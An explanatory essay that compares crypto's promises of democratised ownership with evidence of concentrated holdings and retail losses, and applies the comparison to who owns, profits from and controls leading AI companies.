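# What crypto's promises and results suggest about AI and the distribution of power

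## What crypto and AI promised, and how concentration is measured

Cryptocurrencies, or crypto, are digital assets that people own and trade through ledgers shared among many computers, with no bank or government in charge of the record. The first, Bitcoin, launched in 2009. By 2025 the total market value of crypto was above $3.4 trillion (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025, *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*). Promoters have long described the technology as democratising because it would let anyone with an internet connection pay, invest and own a piece of the networks they used. Yet much of the ownership, profit and control went to a small group.

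The companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now describe their products in similar words. Whether crypto's record casts doubt on those descriptions depends on why crypto turned out as it did and whether the same causes operate in AI. The technologies also differ in ways that could matter a great deal. People can benefit from using AI without owning a share of it, and AI may come to do much of the work that people now do for pay.

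### How a blockchain works

Digital money has a copying problem. Anyone can duplicate a file, so a person receiving a digital coin needs to know that the payer has not already spent it elsewhere. The ordinary solution is a bank that sees every payment and decides which came first. Satoshi Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin* (2008), proposed a public record in the bank's place. (The name is a pseudonym, and nobody has established who used it.)

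Each owner of bitcoin has a public key, which works roughly like an account number, and a private key, which produces signatures. To pay someone, the owner signs a message that passes the coin to the recipient's public key and broadcasts it to the network. Computers on the network group new payments into blocks. Each block includes a hash of the previous block, which is a short fingerprint computed from that block's contents. These hashes link the blocks into a chain, called a blockchain. Changing an old payment would change its block's hash and break every link that follows.

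To add a block, a computer has to find a number that gives the block's hash a required run of zeros, which it can only do by trial and error. This is called mining. The miner who succeeds receives newly created coins and any fees that payers have attached. If miners find blocks too quickly, the software makes the puzzle harder. When two versions of the record circulate, the network's computers build on the one that took the most computation to produce.

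A cheat who wants to take back a payment must therefore redo the work and overtake everybody else. Nakamoto calculated that if an attacker has 10% of the network's computing power, a seller who waits for five further blocks faces less than a one in a thousand risk of losing the payment. To keep the risk that low, the seller must wait for 24 blocks if the attacker has 30%, and 340 if the attacker has 45%. An attacker with half or more catches up eventually, however long the seller waits. That attacker still cannot spend other people's coins, because the other computers would reject the forged signatures. But a majority of the computing power is enough to rewrite recent history, so much of the argument about crypto is about who holds that majority.

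Some newer blockchains choose block producers by how many tokens they commit, known as their stake, instead of by computing power. A token is any unit on a blockchain that people can hold and trade. Some tokens serve as currency, and others give their holders votes on how a project runs. A wallet is one or more addresses that hold tokens, and one person can have many wallets. Most newcomers buy tokens through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers. Customers often leave their tokens in the exchange's own wallets, so a single wallet may hold tokens belonging to millions of people, who rely on the exchange to let them withdraw.

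### What crypto's promoters promised

Nakamoto's own promise was only that two willing parties could pay each other online without going through a financial institution. Nakamoto argued that banks' mediation adds costs that rule out small casual payments, and that the chance of a reversal makes merchants demand more information from customers than they would otherwise need. The paper doesn't discuss spreading wealth equally. New coins go to miners to give them an incentive and to put coins into circulation, since no central authority issues them.

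Nakamoto came closest to the language of democracy with the phrase "one-CPU-one-vote", a CPU being a computer's main processor. Nakamoto preferred this to one vote per internet address because a cheat could easily collect addresses. Votes still belong to machines, though, so somebody with a thousand processors has a thousand votes. It is therefore a little unfair to fault the 2008 paper for failing to make people equal, as the larger claims came from later promoters.

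Token sales extended the promise from paying to investing. A project would sell its tokens to the public before its network existed and use the money to build it. Ethereum, now the second-largest blockchain by market value, raised money this way, on terms set out in *Launching the Ether Sale* (Buterin, 2014). Anyone with bitcoin could buy through a website. One bitcoin bought 2,000 ether for the first 14 days, and the rate then fell to 1,337 by the end of the 42-day sale, so the last buyers paid about 50% more per ether than the first. The project also created extra ether for early contributors, equal to 9.9% of the amount sold, and the same amount for a non-profit foundation. Together these made up about a sixth of the starting supply. Buterin wrote that ether was a product, not an investment, and that it "does not give you voting rights over anything". Buyers who lost their wallet file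 or its password would permanently lose access to their ether.

Lawyers also argued for such sales. Preston, in *Initial Coin Offerings*, objected that US securities law kept eager American investors from helping to fund the next generation of technology companies. On this view, the barrier itself was unjust, and an open sale removed it.

Chris Dixon made the most ambitious version of the argument. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and large crypto investor with more than $7.6 billion in its crypto funds, according to Ju and colleagues. In *The Read Write Own Manifesto*, Dixon writes that the early web let anyone read, social networks then let anyone publish, and blockchains are now "democratizing ownership", so that "anyone can become a network stakeholder". He argues that a company that owns a network can attract users and later change the rules against them,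 as he thinks the large internet platforms did. In his account, a blockchain's rules sit in software that no single company can alter, and its tokens give users both a vote and a share of the rising value.

Molly White, a prominent crypto critic, reviewed Dixon's book in Citation Needed's *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*. She pointed out that blockchains change their code regularly, and Dixon himself acknowledges that a community can agree to do so. A determined group can capture that process. She also complained that fifteen years of blockchains had produced mainly speculation "that has enriched a few at the expense of many". Dixon partly answers the complaint about speculation by distinguishing a "casino" culture of traders from a "computer" culture of patient builders. He has less of an answer to the concern about rule changes. If token holders can vote to change the rules, a user's protection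 depends on how the votes are actually distributed, which design alone cannot determine.

### What AI companies and officials say

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as Gioino (2026) reported after the company restructured as a for-profit business. Its charter, reproduced in the document archive ETO AGORA, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company also commits in the charter to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power".

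Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since been more specific. The first principle in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is "Democratization", which has two parts: access to AI for everyone, and key decisions made through democratic processes and not only by AI laboratories. About six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also addressed money, ruling out any future in which a few organisations hold the bulk of AI's power and also take "most of the upside".

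In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*). He thought that fear of AI escaping human control could lead to this by persuading people to give up liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and wants stronger regulation, and noted that OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed. Altman may well be right about the danger, but he leads one of the companies that could end up in control, and his worry is not evidence that OpenAI will share that control.

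That month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that the way to check concentrated power is to "put the technology in everybody's hands". He promised free or affordable access for all, with an auction to supply computing power to paying users, and said Meta would again release some models for anyone to download. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta, he rejected the idea that extreme concentration of power could be the safe path. His proposal assumes that if everyone can use AI, nobody will dominate. That assumption needs its own support, partly because an auction tends to direct scarce computing power to whoever will pay most for it.

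Officials also use the language of democratization. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, compared AI with the printing press and the internet and suggested that "AI may democratize capability itself". He presented this as one scenario, alongside another in which a few firms take most of the returns (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?*). In the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 (published by India's Ministry of External Affairs), governments used the heading "Democratizing AI Resources" for a passage about making AI affordable and accessible to all countries.

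Researchers are no more precise about what they mean by democratisation. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on machine learning and language technology that used the word as an explicit theme. About 59% did not explain how democratisation would happen, and 75% did not state a goal for it. Those that did state a goal mostly named wider access and use.

### Access, gains, control and political influence

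Much of the confusion comes from using the word "democratising" for several things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts how AI companies use the word into four kinds: democratising the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. It finds that these can conflict. For example, if the public wants tight restrictions on a dangerous model, democratic governance means less access to it.

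A slightly different division works better for a comparison with crypto. *Access* is the ability to use or buy something, and it covers what Seger and colleagues call use and development. *Gains* are the money or other benefits people receive as owners or users. *Control* is the ability to decide how a system works and who may use it. *Political influence* is the ability to shape laws, elections and public decisions. Seger and colleagues don't list political influence separately, but it deserves its own category because people who grow rich from a technology can spend the money on changing the rules for everyone else.

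In practice, some of these four can be widely spread while others are concentrated. By Dixon's account, billions of people got useful services in the social media era, often free, while a few companies took control of the networks. Crypto shows a similar split in a recent token sale. In November 2025, Monad, a new blockchain, sold tokens to the public through the exchange Coinbase. Coinbase's *Get early access to upcoming tokens* records 85,800 participants from 70 countries, under an allocation method meant to ensure broad participation. But the sale covered only 7.5% of the supply. According to the trade outlet TokenPost, the founding team held about 27% and venture capital investors another 20%. Claims on any future gains were therefore concentrated, even though access to the sale was broad.

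The gains from AI can also spread widely while access to it stays narrow. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which somebody could repurpose to design chemical weapons. Few people need such a tool, so a small number of licensed laboratories could run it while the medicines went to every patient who needed them. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which an AI firm would bind itself to donate part of any extremely large profits. That would share the gains without changing who controls the models.

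Downloadable models are harder to classify because they give people some control as well as access. When a company releases a model's trained parameters, people can run and alter their own copies, and nobody else can switch those copies off. But these users have no say in what the company trains next.

Seger and colleagues go further and rank governance above the rest. They argue that wider access or shared profits are good only if the people affected would choose them, and that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Readers who doubt the ranking because a public vote can be unwise can still follow the advice about wording.

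### Measuring concentration

Researchers use several numerical measures to assess whether a small group holds most of something. Suppose each holder *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the total.

- The **top share** is the fraction that the largest holder, or the largest few, have between them.
- The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of holders and divides by 2*n*² times the average holding, where *n* is the number of holders. It is 0 when all holdings are equal and approaches 1 when one holder among many has everything.
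- The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index** (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*p*ᵢ². It is 1 for a monopoly and falls towards 0 as holders multiply.
- The **Nakamoto coefficient** is the smallest number of holders who together have a majority. Ju and colleagues set the bar at 51%.
- **Shannon entropy** is −Σ*p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, in bits. It is 0 when one holder has everything, and it rises both with the number of holders and with the evenness of their shares.

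Three small examples show how they behave.

| Shares | Largest share | Gini | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.36 |

In the uneven split, the large holder's share differs from each of the three small holders' shares by 0.6. The Gini formula counts every pair twice, so the differences sum to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8 gives a Gini of 0.45. The HHI is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 from the large holder plus 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 from the small ones, or about 1.36 bits.

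The Gini coefficient is 0 for both two equal holders and four equal holders, although power is more dispersed among four. It would also be 0 for a single owner of everything, because there are no other holders to compare with. Ju and colleagues conclude that the Gini coefficient measures inequality, not decentralisation, and they prefer entropy, which gives a different value in each case.

The 70-10-10-10 split is less concentrated than two equal halves when measured by entropy (1.36 bits versus 1 bit), because the three small holders add to the total. It is slightly more concentrated when measured by the HHI, because squaring makes small shares count for very little. Under majority rule, the 70% holder decides everything alone, which neither of two equal holders can do. The top share and the Nakamoto coefficient are therefore more useful to someone worried about a single actor taking over,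 and a high entropy figure should offer them little reassurance. But the Nakamoto coefficient assumes that a majority confers control, which is true of mining but often false elsewhere. A company with 51% of AI customers does not thereby decide what the other 49% may do.

The choice of formula may matter less than the choice of what to count. In *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier studies, tested their methods on live blockchain data, and found that routine decisions in preparing the data, such as dropping wallets below a certain balance, had a large effect on the results. If the four equal wallets in the example above belong to two people with two wallets each, the true entropy is 1 bit, not 2. If an analyst adds 96 empty wallets to the same four, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.96, but the entropy, the HHI and the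 Nakamoto coefficient don't change. Whereas split wallets make ownership look less concentrated than it is, counting an exchange as one holder makes it look more concentrated, though that count may describe fairly well who can freeze the tokens.

Concentration in mining is also hard to measure because nobody can observe a miner's computing power directly. Researchers infer it from the share of blocks each miner produces, so a miner who produced 20 of the last 100 blocks probably has about 20% of the power. The estimate is noisy if it covers a short period and obscures recent changes if it covers a long one. Ovezik and colleagues also found that in mining-based blockchains the number of participants and the evenness of their shares behave as distinct quantities, so an increase in the number of miners is weak evidence that control is spreading. Ju and colleagues used entropy to track seven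 blockchains and found different trends for different parts of the same system.

Each number also describes only the resource it was calculated from. The distribution of tokens helps show who gains, and who has control where tokens carry votes. Shares of mined blocks help show who controls the ledger, and a count of users helps show how many people have access. For AI, the nearest equivalents are shares of computing power, revenue, company stock and users, but there is no public ledger where outsiders could look them up.

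## Who owned the assets before prices rose

An open market can leave most of the gains with a few people even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten people buy 80 of a currency's 100 coins at $1 each. A thousand more people then buy the other 20 at $50 each, and the price later rises to $100.

| | Ten early holders | Thousand later buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 80 | 20 |
| Price paid per coin | $1 | $50 |
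| Total paid | $80 | $1,000 |
| Value at $100 a coin | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Total profit | $7,920 | $1,000 |
| Profit per person | $792 | $1 |

The later buyers have doubled their money. The early holders are 1% of the owners and put in 7% of the money, but they have 89% of the profit.

The early holders get more of the profit mainly because they own more coins, and partly because they paid less for each one. If they had also paid $50, they would still take 80% of the profit, because they own 80% of the coins. Their lower purchase price adds only nine percentage points, and it adds less as the price rises. At $1,000 a coin, their share is 81%. Having paid less matters most when the price falls. At $40 a coin, the later buyers have lost a fifth of their money, while the early holders still have 40 times what they paid.

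The example overstates the early holders' gains, which are only paper profits. If all ten tried to sell at once, the price would probably drop well below $100. The example also uses a coin that succeeded. Early buyers of failed coins lost what they put in, so part of a winner's profit is a reward for risk, and a large profit is not by itself evidence of unfairness. Still, giving everyone the right to buy does not determine how much each person ends up owning.

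### Who holds bitcoin

Bitcoin is a good place to look for this pattern because anyone can read its whole payment history. That history lists addresses rather than people. Addresses are free to create, and by June 2021 there were 896 million. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, set out to link them to their owners.

They first grouped addresses that had been used in the same payment. A payment from several addresses needs a signature for each, so one owner probably controls them all. They then named the groups using addresses that businesses' users had posted on forums and websites, and a commercial database for tracing money laundering. This identified 1,043 entities, including 393 exchanges.

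It was harder to tell rich individuals from exchanges. At the end of 2020, 2,258 addresses each held at least 1,000 bitcoin, for a total of 7.9 million, almost half of the supply. Many of these addresses were exchanges' "cold wallets", which hold customers' pooled coins under keys kept offline, so the total doesn't by itself prove that ownership was concentrated, though people often quote such figures as proof. Makarov and Schoar traced the payments that had funded each large balance. If the payments came from an exchange or another large, active group of addresses, they classed the balance as an intermediary's. If they came from a miner, or from an old group of addresses that could not be an exchange's cold wallet, they classed it as an individual's. They attributed 1,154 of the addresses to intermediaries and 1,013 to individuals.

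A cruder rule applied to smaller balances. An unidentified group with between 1 and 1,000 bitcoin counted as an individual if it had been inactive throughout 2020, since a working exchange was unlikely to be inactive for a year.

By this estimate, intermediaries held 5.5 million bitcoin at the end of 2020 and individuals held 8.5 million. The top 1,000 individual investors had about 3 million, and the top 10,000 had about 5 million. Roughly 4.5 million more bitcoin were not assigned to either intermediaries or individuals. Some of these belonged to active traders or to people with less than one bitcoin outside an exchange, so the study is a better guide to large holders than to small ones.

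In a revised version of their paper, Makarov and Schoar (2022) compared bitcoin ownership with US wealth. The top 10,000 owners held 26% of all bitcoin. They made up about 0.014% of owners, based on an estimate from the exchange Crypto.com that 71 million people owned bitcoin in January 2021. The richest 0.1% of US households, proportionally a group seven times as large, held about 16% of the country's wealth.

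The number of owners is uncertain. Fortune (2021) reported the same research alongside an estimate of 114 million owners, which would make the top group less than 0.01% of them. The comparison is also a little unfair to Bitcoin because it sets one asset against everything households own. Ownership of a single asset is usually more concentrated than ownership of wealth as a whole, if only because most people have none of it. But the calculation also favors Bitcoin in one way, since it leaves out people who own no bitcoin, while the wealth figures include households with nothing.

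Lost coins could make ownership look more concentrated than it is. Someone who bought thousands of bitcoin for a few dollars and then lost the key would still appear in the data as a large holder. Makarov and Schoar checked for this by looking at when each address was last active. Of the coins belonging to the top 10,000, about 1.6 million had not moved since 2017. If all of these were lost, the rest of the group would still have about 19% of the remaining supply. Dormant coins are also not always lost. One address from 2010 with 489 bitcoin became active again after more than 11 years.

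The opposite error is to count one owner as several people because they have many addresses. A careful person can defeat the grouping method by never combining two addresses in a payment. Nakamoto's coins are the largest known example. More than a million bitcoin from the currency's first days sit in about 20,000 addresses, which Makarov and Schoar treated as belonging to 20,000 different people with about 50 bitcoin each. That is too few for a place in the top 10,000, which required 93. If one living person controls them all, the top group's share rises from 26% to about 31%. Makarov and Schoar regard their overall result as a lower bound, which seems right unless very many of the dormant coins are permanently lost.

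The big holders were not necessarily early. Makarov and Schoar dated each individual balance by the first transaction of the addresses that held it. They found that, apart from Nakamoto's coins, large balances built up in 2014 and again in late 2017 and early 2018, when the price soared and then crashed. Some of these may belong to old owners who had moved their coins to new addresses, but others probably belong to wealthy people who arrived later and bought a lot. So how much people could afford to buy, as well as when they bought, may explain much of the concentration.

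Makarov and Schoar also found that intermediaries' holdings had been growing since 2014. Such a pool can spread the gains from ownership among many people while leaving one company in control of the coins. Fickser (2022), in *Is Cryptocurrency Selling Out to Centralization?*, reported that Coinbase held about 1 million bitcoin and had 73 million users. That averages less than 0.014 bitcoin per user, but outsiders can't see how evenly the coins are spread because only Coinbase has records of individual balances.

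Newer pooled holdings also separate gains from control. Exchange-traded funds have held bitcoin for US investors since January 2024, and some listed companies, notably Strategy, keep large reserves of it. Their shareholders gain or lose with the price, while a fund manager or a board decides what happens to the coins. How widely the gains spread depends on who owns shares.

### Coins set aside for insiders

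Bitcoin reserved no coins for its creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, who mined under the same rules as everyone else but had very few competitors in the first months. Later projects often gave their founders an advantage in the rules themselves. Ethereum, for example, created extra ether for early contributors and its foundation.

Zcash, a 2016 offshoot of Bitcoin with stronger privacy, had a "Founders Reward". Like Bitcoin, it has a limit of 21 million coins, and 10% of what miners produced, or 2.1 million coins, was to go to the founders, investors, employees and advisers of the company behind it. Fickser writes that these insiders received their share "right up front", but the company blog post he quotes describes a share handed out gradually, as miners produced the coins. The timing matters because insiders who receive their coins over several years profit only if the project lasts.

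In many token projects, venture capital funds buy before the public can. They did so at Monad, where the team and its backers held more than six times as many tokens as the public sale offered.

These insiders usually can't sell straight away, because their tokens unlock on a schedule that often runs for several years. The schedule gives the team a reason to keep working, but it also means that a young token can look scarcer than it is. Suppose a project has 100 million tokens, of which 10 million trade freely at $2. The tokens in circulation are worth $20 million, but at the same price all the tokens together would be worth $200 million. If insiders want to sell as the other 90 million unlock, the price will fall unless many new buyers appear. If it falls to 50 cents, an insider who paid 10 cents still has five times their original investment, while a member of the public who paid $2 has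 lost three-quarters of theirs.

An attentive buyer can anticipate this because, as Fickser points out, the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap lists both the circulating supply and the maximum supply of each currency. He doesn't blame founders for keeping a share of what they build, and there is a reasonable case for it, since somebody has to pay the developers before a network has any users. His complaint is that founders and early investors have ended up with too large a share, leaving a distribution he thinks is more unequal than ordinary finance produces. His evidence is weaker than Makarov and Schoar's because he relies mostly on counts of addresses, which he admits can err in both directions.

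### Who owns the leading AI companies

In AI, the nearest thing to an early bitcoin is a share in a company that has not yet listed on a stock exchange. Such companies choose their own investors, and US law largely limits these sales to institutions and people above certain levels of income or wealth. Preston objected to this kind of barrier when defending token sales. Bitcoin gave the public more access than the AI companies have, because its first owners needed only a computer and an unusual interest in the subject.

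Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed the most about its owners. Its shares had no public market before its initial public offering (IPO), according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold shares in the IPO at $83 each and that trading had begun on 19 November 2026. Amazon had invested much earlier, through notes from 2023 and 2024 that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the IPO price, those shares were worth about 40 times and 16 times what Amazon paid, respectively. Amazon had taken the risk that a young company would fail, but few members of the public could have taken that risk on the same terms.

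*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google owned 13.4%. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion and had a paper gain of about $260 billion. Amazon also holds unconverted notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%. Neither company's shares carry a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so Amazon and Google's large claim on the gains does not give them control.

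Retail investors, members of the public who invest small sums, bought a little over 1% of Anthropic at the offer price. The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, or about 8.5% of the company on Lichtenberg's share counts. About 15% of those shares went to retail investors, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). Even Monad offered the public a larger share, 7.5% of its tokens.

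CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied also received no shares. Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, said that every customer who wanted the stock received at least one share. Anyone who wanted more had to buy in the market, where the price touched $115.10 on the first day and closed 17% above the offer. If the shares reach $166, buyers at the offer price will have doubled their money, as the later buyers did in the coin example, while the shares Amazon bought at its lowest price will be worth 79 times what it paid.

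Someone who buys bitcoin on an exchange usually pays an earlier holder, but most of the money from Anthropic's IPO went to the company. Investors paid $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion that it can spend on computing power and research. Existing shareholders sold less than $2 billion of stock. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported a week before trading began that the founders accounted for $1.75 billion of that. Late buyers were therefore mostly paying for the company's expansion, and the early investors' gains remained largely on paper.

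One of OpenAI's largest owners is a charity, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. It has 26% of the company, and Microsoft has 27%, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). The Foundation's interest, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). If the Foundation eventually spends that on the public, OpenAI's gains could reach many people who own no shares. Its grants in 2025 came to only about $41 million, or 0.025% of that value. This may be partly because shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash.

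OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing and that it "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Investors already valued the company at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Unless that value collapses before the IPO, public investors will again be buying after most of the early rise in price.

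The public could, however, invest in AI companies before 2026. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, presented the listing as individual investors' first access to frontier AI, but that is true only of companies whose main business is developing the most capable models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta also build such models, and anyone with a brokerage account could have bought shares in both, or in the chipmaker Nvidia, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. SpaceX, which pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused company, also listed before Anthropic.

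Some of the private gains also reach public shareholders. Amazon's stakes in private companies gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Anyone who owned Amazon shares had a small claim on that gain.

### Who owns shares in general

The right to buy shares in Nvidia or Amazon is of little use to a household with no savings. In the US, the bottom half of households have less than 3% of all wealth, while the top tenth have 59% and the top 0.1% have 15%, according to Federal Reserve figures that Barr cites. He adds that wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, so people who already own rising assets tend to get richer faster than those who live on wages.

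Shares are distributed even more unequally. The top fifth of US earners own 87% of directly held shares and mutual funds, worth $49.8 trillion, while the bottom two-fifths own $1.7 trillion, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Lichtenberg (2026), *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*. Since the lower group has twice as many people, the average member of the top fifth owns nearly 60 times as much in shares and gains nearly 60 times as much when prices rise by the same percentage. As in the coin example, most of the profit goes to those who could afford to buy the most, and this would be true even if everybody had bought the same stock on the same day.

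US household wealth rose by roughly $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and about half of the increase came from shares that households owned directly. If those gains were split in proportion to existing shareholdings, the top fifth of households received around $9 trillion. AI companies did not cause all of the increase, but Morgan Stanley expected AI-related stocks to supply nearly 40% of the earnings growth of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2026 and 2027.

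Pension and index funds spread some of these gains more widely. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's size, and millions of people own such funds through retirement accounts. Many of them have never chosen a stock, yet they owned Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet throughout the AI boom. Unlike early bitcoin owners, they didn't have to guess which technology would succeed or when to buy, so on this point the stock market has served ordinary savers better than crypto did.

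How much each saver gains depends on the type of plan. In a retirement account, the saver receives the whole return, though a small balance earns a small amount. In a traditional pension, the employer promises a set income, so if the fund's shares do well, the employer may be able to contribute less, while the pensioner mainly gets more confidence that the promised income will be paid. Counting everyone with a pension as an owner of AI companies therefore exaggerates how far the gains spread, even if the fund does own the shares on their behalf.

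Index funds also generally can't buy a company's shares until it lists. People who saved through these funds missed Anthropic's rise from $2.09 to $83 a share, except for what they gained through the funds' shares in Amazon and Google.

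## What happened to people who bought late

Rising crypto prices attracted many newcomers, who bought from earlier holders before prices fell. They could still have made money if prices had kept rising. The most detailed evidence comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks.

### Newcomers followed the price

In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (2022), Auer, Cornelli and colleagues collected data on downloads and daily use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. Bitcoin rose from $250 at the start of the period to a peak of $69,000 in November 2021, while the number of people opening an app each day rose from about 119,000 to 32.5 million.

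On average, the number of users rose about two months after the price did. A 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% more daily users, or 0.9% after controlling for stock markets, gold, inflation and economic uncertainty. Nearly 40% of users were men under 35.

New buyers also push prices up, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the price attracted them. Auer and colleagues therefore looked at two price falls that began with disruptions to mining. In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. The price fell by 39%, and the inflow of new users in other countries slowed by 30%. In January 2022 riots in Kazakhstan disrupted mining there. The price fell by 19%, and the inflow of new users in other countries slowed by 15%. The test isn't perfect, since news of the Chinese crackdown could have scared off buyers elsewhere even if the price had not moved.

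In a further statistical model, the price and the number of users affected each other. An unexpected 15-point jump in the price brought 3% more users straight away, and the number kept growing for seven months. An unexpected 12-point jump in users raised the price by about 6% at once, though this effect faded within two months. The paper's conclusion says that new entry does not help predict price increases, but its results section reports that it does. A price rise can therefore attract newcomers who push the price up further for a while, and the same process can run in reverse once newcomers stop arriving.

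### Who sold to them

Miners create new bitcoin slowly, so newcomers must buy most of their coins from existing holders. It is harder to tell whether those sellers were mainly the largest holders. Auer and colleagues sorted bitcoin addresses by balance and found that when the price rose, addresses with less than one bitcoin tended to gain coins, while those with more than 100,000 tended to lose them.

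*Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023) extended the app data to mid-December 2022 and examined two crashes from that year. In May, TerraUSD, a token designed to stay at $1, fell to almost nothing within days. Crypto assets lost more than $450 billion in value between May and June. In November, the exchange FTX went bankrupt after customers rushed to withdraw their money, and bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value within days.

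People used the main exchange apps more after both shocks. In the days that followed, total holdings fell in addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoin and rose in smaller ones, especially those with less than one bitcoin. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that larger investors "probably cashed out at the expense of smaller holders".

Large addresses could also have shrunk, and small ones grown, without anyone selling. Makarov and Schoar found that about half of these large addresses belonged to exchanges and other intermediaries in 2020, and customers frightened by the failure of FTX had good reason to move their coins from exchanges to their own wallets. The movements were also small, at most about 2% of each group's holdings. In the earlier data on rising prices, the price and the other factors in the model together explained less than 1% of the variation in holdings. So the evidence that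 newcomers arrived after price rises is fairly strong, but the evidence that the biggest holders sold to them is only suggestive.

### What the typical user lost

Neither BIS study had data on what people paid for bitcoin. Auer and colleagues estimated profits and losses in two ways that each depend on assumptions about how people behaved.

A first estimate is based on the assumption that everyone bought bitcoin on the day they downloaded a crypto app. About 73% of downloads came when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022, so nearly three-quarters of users would have lost money by then.

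In the second estimate, each user bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterwards, and never sold. Under these assumptions, 81% of users were at a loss. The median user had invested $900 and lost $431, or 48%. Cornelli and colleagues reported the same median loss as of December 2022 and found that a majority of users had probably lost money in nearly every country. That share was even higher in several emerging economies, including Brazil, India and Turkey.

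These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Some people who downloaded an app never bought anything, some sold at a profit in 2021, and some bought coins that did much worse than bitcoin. Many people also had several apps, so the studies counted them more than once. Auer and colleagues recorded around 700 million instances of monthly use in mid-2022, while a separate estimate put the number of crypto owners a year earlier at a little over 220 million. The 73% is therefore better understood as a share of downloads than of people.

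### The same purchases four years later

The date of the valuation matters even more. Bitcoin was worth around $16,000 in November 2022, but it reached a record above $126,000 in October 2025. At that price, the share of users with losses in the BIS simulations would have fallen from 81% to zero if they had stopped buying in 2022 and kept their coins, because nobody in the data could have paid more than $69,000.

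The price then fell through most of 2026. Bitcoin futures, contracts that track bitcoin's price, traded at roughly $97,000 early in the year and $59,000 on 2 December, according to ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026). Two days later bitcoin itself was at $49,581, its lowest price since August 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026). The table shows what a single $1,000 purchase would have been worth on different dates, before fees and inflation.

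| Date | Approximate bitcoin price | Bought at $20,000 | Bought at $69,000 | Bought at $126,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $16,000 | $800 | $230 | – |
| October 2025 | $126,000 | $6,300 | $1,830 | $1,000 |
| Early 2026 | $97,000 | $4,850 | $1,410 | $770 |
| July 2026 | $63,000 | $3,150 | $910 | $500 |
| 4 December 2026 | $49,581 | $2,480 | $720 | $390 |

Someone who bought at the 2021 peak had lost more than three-quarters of their money after one year, was up 83% after four, and was down 28% after five. Someone who bought at $20,000, whom the BIS studies counted as a loser, had more than doubled their money by December 2026.

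The median user in the monthly simulation would also have recovered. At $16,000 a coin, the $469 they had left was about 0.029 bitcoin. If they had stopped buying and held, that bitcoin would have been worth around $3,700 at the 2025 peak and $1,450 in December 2026, compared with the $900 they had put in. Even if the simulation had valued bitcoin at $20,000 a coin, their holding would have been worth about $1,160 in December 2026.

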